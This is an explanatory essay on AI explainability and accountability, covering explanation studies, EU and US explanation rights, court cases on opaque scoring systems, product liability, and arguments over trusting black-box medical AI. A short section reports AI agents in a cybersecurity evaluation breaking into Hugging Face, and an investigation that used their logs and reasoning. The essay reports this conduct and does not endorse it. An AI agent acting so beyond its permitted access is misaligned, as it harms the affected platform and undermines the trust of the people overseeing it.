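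Forcing people to think has drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions. It helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance, and trusted them least. A company that chose among these designs by asking users which they trusted would tend to pick one that leaves users accepting more of the AI's wrong suggestions.

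The account also implies that explanations can help a loan officer less than they can help someone in a maze. An explanation can point her to the applicant's record of missed payments, which she can check, but nobody can check in advance whether the applicant will repay.

### Explanations from language models

A language model can give its reasons as a fluent argument, which a reader may find easier to follow than a list of weights. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats.

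| Format | Average length | Model's accuracy | Doctors' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that doctors followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 209 words | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

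The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Doctors who saw the list of five were more likely to follow a wrong first choice when the explanation was also wrong, so they were evidently not using the explanation's quality to judge the diagnosis.

Doctors overrelied on the model most when they saw the list of five, even though it resembles the way they normally reason and gave them alternatives to consider. Step-by-step reasoning was almost as long but did not have this effect, so length alone cannot explain how much doctors relied on the model. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan and with her knowledge of the disease, which is the kind of easy checking that the maze studies support. For this purpose, the reasoning only has to contain claims she can test, even if it isn't faithful to the model's calculation, as is often the case with a chain of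 thought.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The model's diagnoses were slightly better when it was asked for reasoning, so some of the doctors' gain may have come from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this also excluded the cases where the advice could matter most. The advantage over a bare diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level after adjusting for the doctors' experience and other characteristics. With reasoning, the model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the study provides very little evidence about how doctors handle its mistakes.

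### Accuracy or explanations?

Most people say they want AI to be explainable. Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for an AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate. The median answer was 5 for AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for AI that organises photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. Across all applications, the average rating was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines.

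The researchers then made people choose between accuracy and explainability. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned slightly further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions in which they had cared most about explanations.

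This choice is more extreme than any a hospital or bank would face. An AI that is never accurate is useless no matter how well people understand it, and a simple model is often only slightly less accurate than a complex one. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which might have made accuracy more attractive.

People who had longer to think gave answers that depended more on the situation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries of 18 people each, which met for five days to compare three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. The jurors preferred accuracy in medical scenarios, but in others they valued explainability as much or more, partly because it would help people learn from decisions and improve their prospects. This fits the different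 needs of a patient, who mainly wants the right treatment, and a refused applicant, who has to decide what to do next. Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, but they considered the question much more carefully than someone giving an answer on a slider.

### Trust with and without explanations

Even if researchers learned to explain every decision faithfully, people would not necessarily know when to trust AI. Explanations would help most when they contain something the user can check quickly, and when the user has the time and motivation to check it. As programs improved, users would have less reason to check. If a program is right 99% of the time, checking an answer worth $10 is worth only about 10 cents. A sensible user would then stop reading explanations and miss the few that reveal a mistake.

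An error also often harms someone other than the person who could have checked the decision. If a loan is wrongly refused, the applicant may lose her home while the loan officer loses almost nothing. The officer then has too little reason to check, even though the benefit to the applicant would far outweigh the effort. An explanation sent to the applicant reaches someone who has a much stronger reason to read it and who knows whether the facts about her are right.

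People will probably use black-box AI if they believe it is accurate, judging by what people told Nussberger and colleagues. They would have to base their trust on the system's past results and stated confidence. This could work, since people in experiments by Bansal and colleagues did as well with a confidence score alone as with explanations. But the researchers had first corrected the scores to match how often the program was right, and that correction stays accurate only while new cases resemble the old ones.

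Past results can also mislead. The pneumonia network's high accuracy, for example, gave no hint of the asthma problem.

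## Who answers for a decision that nobody can explain?

People will keep using systems they cannot fully understand, and some of those systems' decisions will be wrong. Accountability means that someone has to answer for those decisions. The political scientist Mark Bovens described it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor, such as a bank, and a forum, such as a court or regulator. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, and the forum can question it and judge its conduct. The actor may face consequences, such as having to pay damages or reverse the decision.

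Each of these steps depends on the one before, and opacity can block any of them. A bank that buys its scores from another company may have no reasons to give a refused applicant. If the bank hands over the model's weights instead, a judge cannot tell from them whether the refusal was lawful. If nobody can show that the program caused the applicant's loss, her case will probably fail.

Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability as one input to accountability, alongside traceability (the ability to find the factors that contributed to a decision) and auditability (the ability to evaluate a system thoroughly). Traceability and auditability usually require logs, which are records a program makes of its actions as it runs.

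### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

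Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, and scholars disagree about whether people have a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). Many also doubt that such a right would be effective, partly because the rules exclude many kinds of automated decision, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes.

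The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has settled part of this dispute. Its first case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

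This left her with nobody to ask. If SCHUFA had decided nothing, it owed her no information about the logic, and the lender did not have that information. The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by treating the score itself as the decision. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Article 22 therefore covers a credit agency's scoring when lenders draw strongly on the score, but a lender that gave it less weight might escape the ruling. The woman had complained in October 2018, more than five years before the ruling, and SCHUFA told the court that it had already erased the disputed score.

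The second case was about what a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information, but the court that had to enforce this finding did not know what to demand.

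According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the judgment, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

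The CJEU requires a description of what the company actually applied, which in effect means the explanation must be faithful. A lender with a points table can provide one easily, but a lender that uses a language model to judge whole applications would struggle, because neither the model's chain of thought nor current interpretability methods reliably show how it used an applicant's data. The court's procedure for companies with secrets to protect doesn't help a company that doesn't know how its own model works.

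Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has also given borrowers a more specific right. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, borrowers can request a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review of the decision, even if the decision was not based solely on the automated part. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* describes the GDPR as an important guide to what this explanation must contain, because the wording is similar, but notes that not everyone accepts this.

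### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

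The organisation that uses the system owes her this explanation, but it needs information from the developer to write one. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, points out that Article 13 requires the developer to supply this information.

Both articles were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 86, so a bank may already owe an explanation while its supplier does not yet have to provide the information needed for it.

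Even the bank's duty is uncertain. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that none of its systems is high-risk yet. The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect. The Act covers these systems only if their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank that installs a scoring program now might owe no explanation under Article 86 unless it makes such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

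Some countries also lack an authority to enforce the Act. Member states had to designate supervisors by August 2025, but several still had not when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed their progress after the Omnibus. Until at least December 2027, an applicant who wants reasons for a decision will do better to rely on the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

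### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify a refused applicant and either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot simply write that her score was too low.

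The reasons must also be the real ones. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that marks applicants down for the age of their car must disclose that, even if the applicants cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

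The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex algorithms in circulars published in 2022 and 2023. It warned lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their model is, and that they may not pick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real one is missing. In May 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects and said it would issue less guidance. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret, so it applies whether or not the bureau supports the circulars.

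A lender that uses a black-box model still has to work out the main reasons for its decision. Feature attribution methods often disagree, so two lenders using the same model could send the same applicant different lists of four reasons, each supported by an attribution method.

State rules vary. From 1 January 2027, Californian regulations will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs and housing, to explain the technology's logic and how it affected the person, if that person asks. The regulations cover only technology that wholly or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the state's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but the law does not require them to give reasons.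 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

### A prisoner, a school district and a welfare system

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS had rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company that owned COMPAS kept its method secret.

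The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the facts behind the score and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But it ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each report to carry a written warning that, among other things, the company does not disclose how it weighs the facts.

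A judge learns from the warning that he cannot fully assess the score, but the warning doesn't help him assess it. Similarly, a defendant can correct a wrong date of birth without learning whether the formula uses age sensibly.

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had more success. Their school district used a private company's program to rate them by their pupils' test results, and aimed to dismiss most of those rated ineffective. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers go forward with their claim that the procedure was unfair, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. A typing error or a fault in the code could have produced a wrong score. Each score also depended on data about other teachers, so no teacher could verify her own score without access to that data.

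The judge wrote that if a public employer makes such important decisions using a secret algorithm that cannot meet basic standards of fairness, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the company's secrets intact. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several public bodies and flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. It kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters could otherwise adapt to it. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague found that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life. The court had too little information to judge whether the intrusion was justified or to rule out discrimination against people in poorer neighbourhoods, and it ruled against the law without requiring proof that SyRI had wrongly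 flagged a particular person.

The Dutch and Texan judges made the organisation that used an opaque system bear the consequences, whereas the Wisconsin court left most of them with the defendant. One reason is that the Wisconsin judges believed the defendant's score had not changed the sentence, while a teacher in Texas could lose her job over a low score.

In all three cases, however, the main obstacle was secrecy. None of the courts had to decide what should happen if an organisation discloses everything about a system but nobody can follow how it reaches its results. The Houston judge's reasoning seems to apply there too, since a teacher could not verify such a score either.

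### What agents leave behind

An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, can leave investigators more evidence than a scoring program does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR published an independent investigation into what the agents had been trying to achieve. Records of the agents' actions, their written reasoning and the messages they exchanged made this possible.

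Investigators can check the agents' written reasoning, which can be false, against their actions and messages written at the time, much as they would in a case involving people. They cannot do this with a loan program that outputs only a single number. Outsiders can make the comparison only if the company has kept the records and shares them. Even then, the records do not explain the agents' internal computations.

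### A sexist refusal, explained in different ways

A right to an explanation works best if the person receiving it can notice that something is wrong. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) tested this with 800 people, divided into eight groups of 100, who imagined that a bank's program had refused them a loan.

John-Mathews trained the programs on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. He then looked for a woman whom the program had refused but would have accepted if she had been a man. Half of the participants imagined themselves in her position and learned that the program used gender. The other half had a similar application, but their program did not use gender. Within each half, one group received no explanation. The others received a points table, a chart of Shapley values or counterfactual explanations stating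 what loan amount or repayment period would have led to approval.

The table shows how many people criticised the decision in their comments and how many wanted to contest it. John-Mathews does not report the figures for people who received no explanation from the program that ignored gender.

| Explanation | Criticised the sexist program | Criticised the other program | Wanted to contest the sexist decision | Wanted to contest the other decision |
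|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Not reported | 58% | Not reported |
| Points table | 51% | 35% | 55% | 39% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 44% | 66% | 43% |
| Counterfactual | 38% | 39% | 37% | 20% |

People who received counterfactual explanations criticised the sexist program no more often than the other one. Only these explanations significantly reduced criticism of the sexist program, from 55% with no explanation to 38%. The share who wanted to contest the decision also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. People considered the sexist decision significantly less fair and trustworthy than the other one only when they received Shapley values.

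John-Mathews concludes that a company free to choose its explanations will tend to select those least useful for exposing injustice, even if it doesn't intend to hide anything. If it tests several letters on customers and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints, it will pick the counterfactual. This is an inference about companies, since the experiment observed only people imagining they were customers.

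The counterfactual explanations left out gender because the researcher included only facts an applicant could change. "You would have got the loan if you were a man" is also a counterfactual explanation, and it would have exposed the program immediately. The result therefore mainly shows what a lender can hide by choosing which facts to mention, rather than a general weakness in counterfactuals. A letter mentioning only the loan amount and repayment period might also fall short of the CJEU's standard, because it would not tell the applicant which of her data the lender had used.

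The results for the points table are less reliable. In the version printed in the paper's appendix, the woman's seven entries add up to 243 points, above the pass mark of 210, but the explanation gives her total as 201. The total of 201 is correct for the program that ignored gender. If participants received this version, the table did not explain the refusal.

The effect also depended on the reader's education. Among people with higher education who received a points table or Shapley values, 78% wanted to contest the sexist decision and 47% wanted to contest the other one. Among those without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%. A right that people have to exercise themselves may therefore protect those who are already better at defending their interests.

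John-Mathews describes two possible remedies. Regulators could set a definition of interpretability and have independent experts examine programs, whatever users think of them. Or developers could plant an injustice in a program and test whether the explanation lets different kinds of people notice it. The first seems more promising, because the second leaves the testing to companies that would benefit if nobody noticed.

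A right to an explanation is therefore useful but cannot secure accountability alone. It let the two women who challenged SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet demand an explanation, and a judge can use a faithful one to decide whether a refusal was lawful. But the person affected has to know about the decision, ask for the reasons, recognise the problem and have the means to pursue it. And a letter explaining one refusal cannot show how the lender treats other applicants.

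### Finding discrimination by counting

An auditor can often detect discrimination without understanding the program. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men. If both groups had the same chance of refusal, their refusal rates would typically differ by about two percentage points, so a ten-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap could still have a lawful reason, such as the women having applied for larger loans, but the lender would have to provide it.

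The auditor can also change only the gender on an application and run the program again. In John-Mathews's example, the woman would then have been approved. This test will find nothing if the program has no entry for gender but infers it from other entries. Counting refusals may still reveal the gap in that case, but neither method shows that a decision was right.

An auditor who counts refusals by gender, religion or ethnic origin needs to know these facts about the applicants. The Omnibus lets more organisations use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards, but it does not require them to look for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Equality bodies may do more with their power to request AI Act documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems. The European Parliament and Council also clarified this power.

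New York City's experience shows how easily an audit requirement can fail. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024, they found such audits for only 18. That does not prove the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. To be effective, a rule would have to give that decision to someone other than the employer.

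### Paying for harm without explaining it

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm its product causes even if it was not careless. Nobody then has to find out whose mistake it was. This gives the company a reason to make the product safer, but only if injured people can win their cases. A safeguard saves the company money if

c < q × d × H

where c is its yearly cost, d is the number of injuries it prevents each year, H is the damages for each injury, and q is the share of injured people who succeed in claiming them.

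Suppose a safeguard for a diagnostic program costs a company €200,000 a year and prevents one injury every two years, with damages of €1 million. If 90% of injured patients win, the safeguard saves the company €450,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. If only 10% can prove that the program was at fault, it saves €50,000, and the company has no financial reason to buy it. A program that is too opaque for patients to prove their cases could therefore also be less safe.

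The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, addresses this problem. Member states had to adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so.

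Sometimes a product is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after full disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court must presume it, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. A patient harmed by a program's wrong diagnosis does not have to explain how the program works to show that proof is too difficult. The burden of the program's opacity falls on the manufacturer, which seems fair because it chose the design.

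However, the directive contains a defence that could help makers of opaque systems. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts will have to decide whether the defence covers a fault that nobody could find because the model was too complex to examine.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive will therefore help some patients but not a refused borrower, a misjudged defendant or someone wrongly flagged for welfare fraud. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

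Discrimination law gives a refused borrower another way to deal with the problem of proof. In 1989, the CJEU considered the case of Danfoss, a Danish company whose employees could not tell how it calculated their pay. The court ruled that if women in a fairly large group earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that its opaque system did not discriminate. EU law on equal treatment of men and women in services similarly shifts the burden of proof once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. An auditor's count of refusals could provide those facts, and the lender would then need to understand its own model well enough to defend it.

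## When is it reasonable to let a black box decide?

Liability rules determine who pays when a black box makes a mistake, but not whether anyone should have used it. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the answer depends more on test results than on explanations. If a program makes fewer mistakes than people do, rejecting it because nobody understands it harms the people it would have helped.

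In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. A patient could refuse the AI surgeon for herself and still think it should be legal. The question also applies to rules that fall short of a ban. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (Reed, Grieman and Early, 2021) points out that if regulators require a humanlike account of a system's reasoning before they allow its use, they will often ban the system in effect, because nobody can supply such an account.

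Hinton's AI surgeon is still hypothetical, but it is closer to reality than it was in 2020. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. One such experiment, at Johns Hopkins University, used organs from pigs.

### Treatments that nobody understood

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes him and spells out the implication: if doctors may prescribe a reliable drug without understanding it, it seems they may also use a reliable program they don't understand.

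London adds that convincing explanations have done harm in medicine by making treatments look better than they were. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed as much tissue as they could because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. But in a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements developed it more often than those who did not, and more of them died.

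London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians also routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

Even if a program scores well, London would let hospitals use it only for the specific task on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare it with ordinary care, and further checks once it is in use. In his view, the pneumonia model's asthma rule correctly predicted who would die under normal treatment, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed treatment.

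Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more general account of why tests can justify trust. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor has good grounds to believe a program's result if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she cannot follow the calculation. With a program that works out chemotherapy doses, for example, she would look for evidence of four kinds:

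- Developers have compared its output with known solutions and real measurements.
- Its results do not depend on some arbitrary simplification in the model.
- Similar programs have a record of working in practice.
- Experts in the field have examined it and judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma argue that explanation methods cannot replace this evidence. A heat map of what supposedly mattered comes from a second program, so a doctor who doesn't know whether that program is faithful to the first now needs evidence about it too. This is a good objection to many after-the-fact explanations, though not to points tables or counterfactual explanations. Durán and Jongsma do accept transparency as a further sign of reliability.

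They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A program might reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first, so the program's accuracy does not settle which group is right.

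### Do people explain themselves any better?

Durán and Jongsma summarise the view of Zerilli and colleagues that AI does not need to be more transparent than human decision-makers. Patients can ask a human surgeon for her reasons, but Zerilli and colleagues argue that no one can effectively inspect human decisions, so demanding more of machines would hold them to a standard that people fail.

Hinton similarly thinks that radiologists recognise a disease without knowing exactly how. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he illustrates this by scrawling a 2 on a piece of paper and asking what makes it a 2. People can name some features if pressed, but he can draw other 2s that have none of them.

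Psychologists have tested how well people know their own reasons. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 people chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

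The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks later objected that position might have influenced people's choices indirectly. If people compared the pairs from left to right and slightly preferred each new one, "it seemed better made" could have been an accurate report of what they thought at the time.

Experiments on choice blindness are harder to dismiss. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they secretly swapped it for the other one. People noticed the swap immediately only 13% of the time. Many of the others explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the wrong face had. In 2012, Hall and Johansson's team secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire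 about moral principles, then asked them to discuss their answers. 69% of people accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and some argued for the opposite of what they had first marked.

We therefore can't justify requiring perfectly faithful explanations from machines by saying that people provide them. But an explanation can be useful even if it misreports what went on in someone's head. Suppose a judge gives a longer sentence because she is irritable, but writes that she did so because the defendant carried a weapon. An appeal court can still check whether he carried one, whether the law allows that reason, and whether she treats other armed defendants the same way.

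People also have a rough idea of the mistakes other people make. Reed and colleagues describe a 2016 crash in which a Tesla apparently mistook another vehicle for part of the sky, an error no human driver should make. They add that until then the cars had driven themselves with far fewer accidents than human drivers would have had. A car with a better accident record than people can still make errors that people should not, and its makers have less experience to help them predict those errors.

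It can be reasonable to hold people and machines to different standards, as long as each can meet theirs. An auditor can rerun a loan program with only the applicant's gender changed, but she cannot do this with a loan officer, who would remember the first application. A program's fault can also affect every bank that uses it, while one officer's prejudice affects only the applicants who come to her. These are reasons to test machines more strictly than people, but not to demand a full account of how they reach their decisions. Surgeons seem to adjust their demands to the stakes. In *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of German surgeons, most were satisfied with a senior surgeon's error level for AI that confirms a diagnosis, but over half wanted AI that recommends treatment to at least match a designated specialist.

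### When the test results stop applying

A reliable program can become unreliable when conditions change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory causes severe cancers in one postcode, so when a scan is unclear, the program correctly leans towards a serious diagnosis for people who live there. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still makes the same adjustment, so some patients have operations they don't need.

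Aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, but many programs change as they receive new data, and even a program that stays the same can fail when its surroundings change. This weakens the comparison between them. Véliz and colleagues add that developers decide how a program works, while how aspirin works is a fact of nature. A patient can therefore complain that developers chose an opaque design when a clearer one would have done.

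Hospitals can also differ from one another at the same moment. *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, says that external validation, which means testing a program on patients from places that did not supply its training data, must become "the standard, not the exception". David Naylor, a physician who worked with Hinton on introducing doctors to AI, says the belief that everything needs a randomised trial is one of the forces slowing AI's adoption. He thinks most of these tools are diagnostic tests that need careful validation instead. But trials support the use of aspirin, so a hospital that skips them for an AI tool cannot justify the tool by comparing it to aspirin.

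### How much would an explanation be worth?

Hinton's figures allow a rough answer. Let q be the probability that conditions have changed without anyone noticing, and assume that the AI surgeon then cures only 50% of patients, while the human surgeon still cures 80%. The AI surgeon's expected cure rate is

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.9 − 0.4q

This is higher than the human surgeon's 0.8 only if q is below 25%. A patient who accepts Hinton's figures can still reasonably choose the human surgeon if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the figures are out of date.

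Now add an explanation that always reveals the change in time. In the factory example, it might mention the postcode to a doctor who knows that the factory has closed. The hospital can then use the AI surgeon under the old conditions and the human surgeon under the new ones, which gives an expected cure rate of

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = 0.9 − 0.1q

| Chance of an unnoticed change (q) | AI surgeon | Human surgeon | AI surgeon with a perfect warning | Value of the warning |
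|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 0 points |
| 10% | 86% | 80% | 89% | 3 points |
| 25% | 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

The last column compares the warning with the better of the two surgeons. A warning helps most when the choice between the surgeons is closest, and not at all when conditions cannot have changed. At q = 10%, it saves 30 patients per 1,000. At that value, the hospital should prefer a system that gives this warning even if it is slightly less accurate, as long as it cures more than about 86.7% of patients under the old conditions.

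Real explanations are less dependable. At q = 10%, if an explanation reveals a change half the time but also leads doctors to overrule the AI surgeon for a fifth of patients when nothing is wrong, the expected cure rate drops to 85.7%, slightly worse than with no explanation. Clinicians in experiments have overlooked faults that explanations plainly displayed, so a hospital can't assume it will get the full three-point gain.

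Counting cures might give the same warning. If the hospital stops using the AI surgeon whenever fewer than 15 of 20 patients recover, it has about a 98% chance of catching the drop to 50% from the first 20 patients affected. Under the old conditions, it would stop needlessly after only about 1% of groups of 20. But on average only ten of the first 20 affected patients would recover, compared with 16 with a human surgeon. An explanation could have warned the hospital before any of them had surgery.

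Monitoring prevents far less harm when results come slowly. Doctors often need years to find out whether they have cured a cancer. If the AI surgeon treats 1,000 patients a year and the hospital has to wait five years for results, it will have lost 1,500 cures before it learns of the change. The hospital could immediately compare new patients' records with those of the patients in the original tests, but this wouldn't detect the factory's closure because the patients' postcodes stay the same.

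Some failures do not appear in the results. A patient who has surgery for a tumour that would never have harmed her will usually be alive and well afterwards, so the hospital counts her as cured. An AI surgeon therefore looks better the more of these operations it performs. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment. London, on the other side of the debate, also wants trials.

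### Who the average leaves out

An average cure rate can hide poor results for some patients. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI surgeon might cure 855 of the 900 in a majority group and 45 of the 100 in a minority. Its overall cure rate is 90%, but minority patients have a 45% chance of being cured by it and an 80% chance with the human surgeon. The hospital would do best to send them to the human surgeon, which would raise the overall rate to 93.5%. It can discover this without an explanation by comparing cure rates between groups, if it thinks to check that group and the group is large enough. An explanation is more useful when nobody suspects which patients are at risk.

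The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad. Reed and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones. The calculation further holds the human surgeon's rate at 80%, although surgeons who rarely operate may lose their skill. If her rate fell to 70%, the AI surgeon would be the better choice up to q = 50%, even though it had not improved.

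### What a success rate does not answer

Prindle Institute (2020), an ethics centre, asks readers to imagine a doctor who tells them they have cancer but gives no reasons when asked. Many people would find this wrong even if the doctor were nearly always right. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* suggests this is because medicine involves relations between people as well as curing disease, and a patient whose doctor relies on a black box cannot get answers to important questions about her treatment.

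Durán and Jongsma reply that patients mainly need to discuss their options. A doctor can describe each treatment's risks and side effects without being able to explain how a program ranked them, just as she can discuss a scan without knowing how the scanner works. If a program offers only the treatment that prolongs life the most, a patient who cares more about avoiding pain has too little choice. They suggest giving the patient a ranked list of treatments instead.

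This answers much of the worry, but the ranking may itself depend on a judgment about how much pain an extra year of life is worth. Véliz and colleagues point out that if neither doctor nor patient can examine the program, they have limited means of finding out what assumptions are built into it. Developers could reduce the problem by disclosing those assumptions and letting patients change them, which would not require anyone to understand the whole network.

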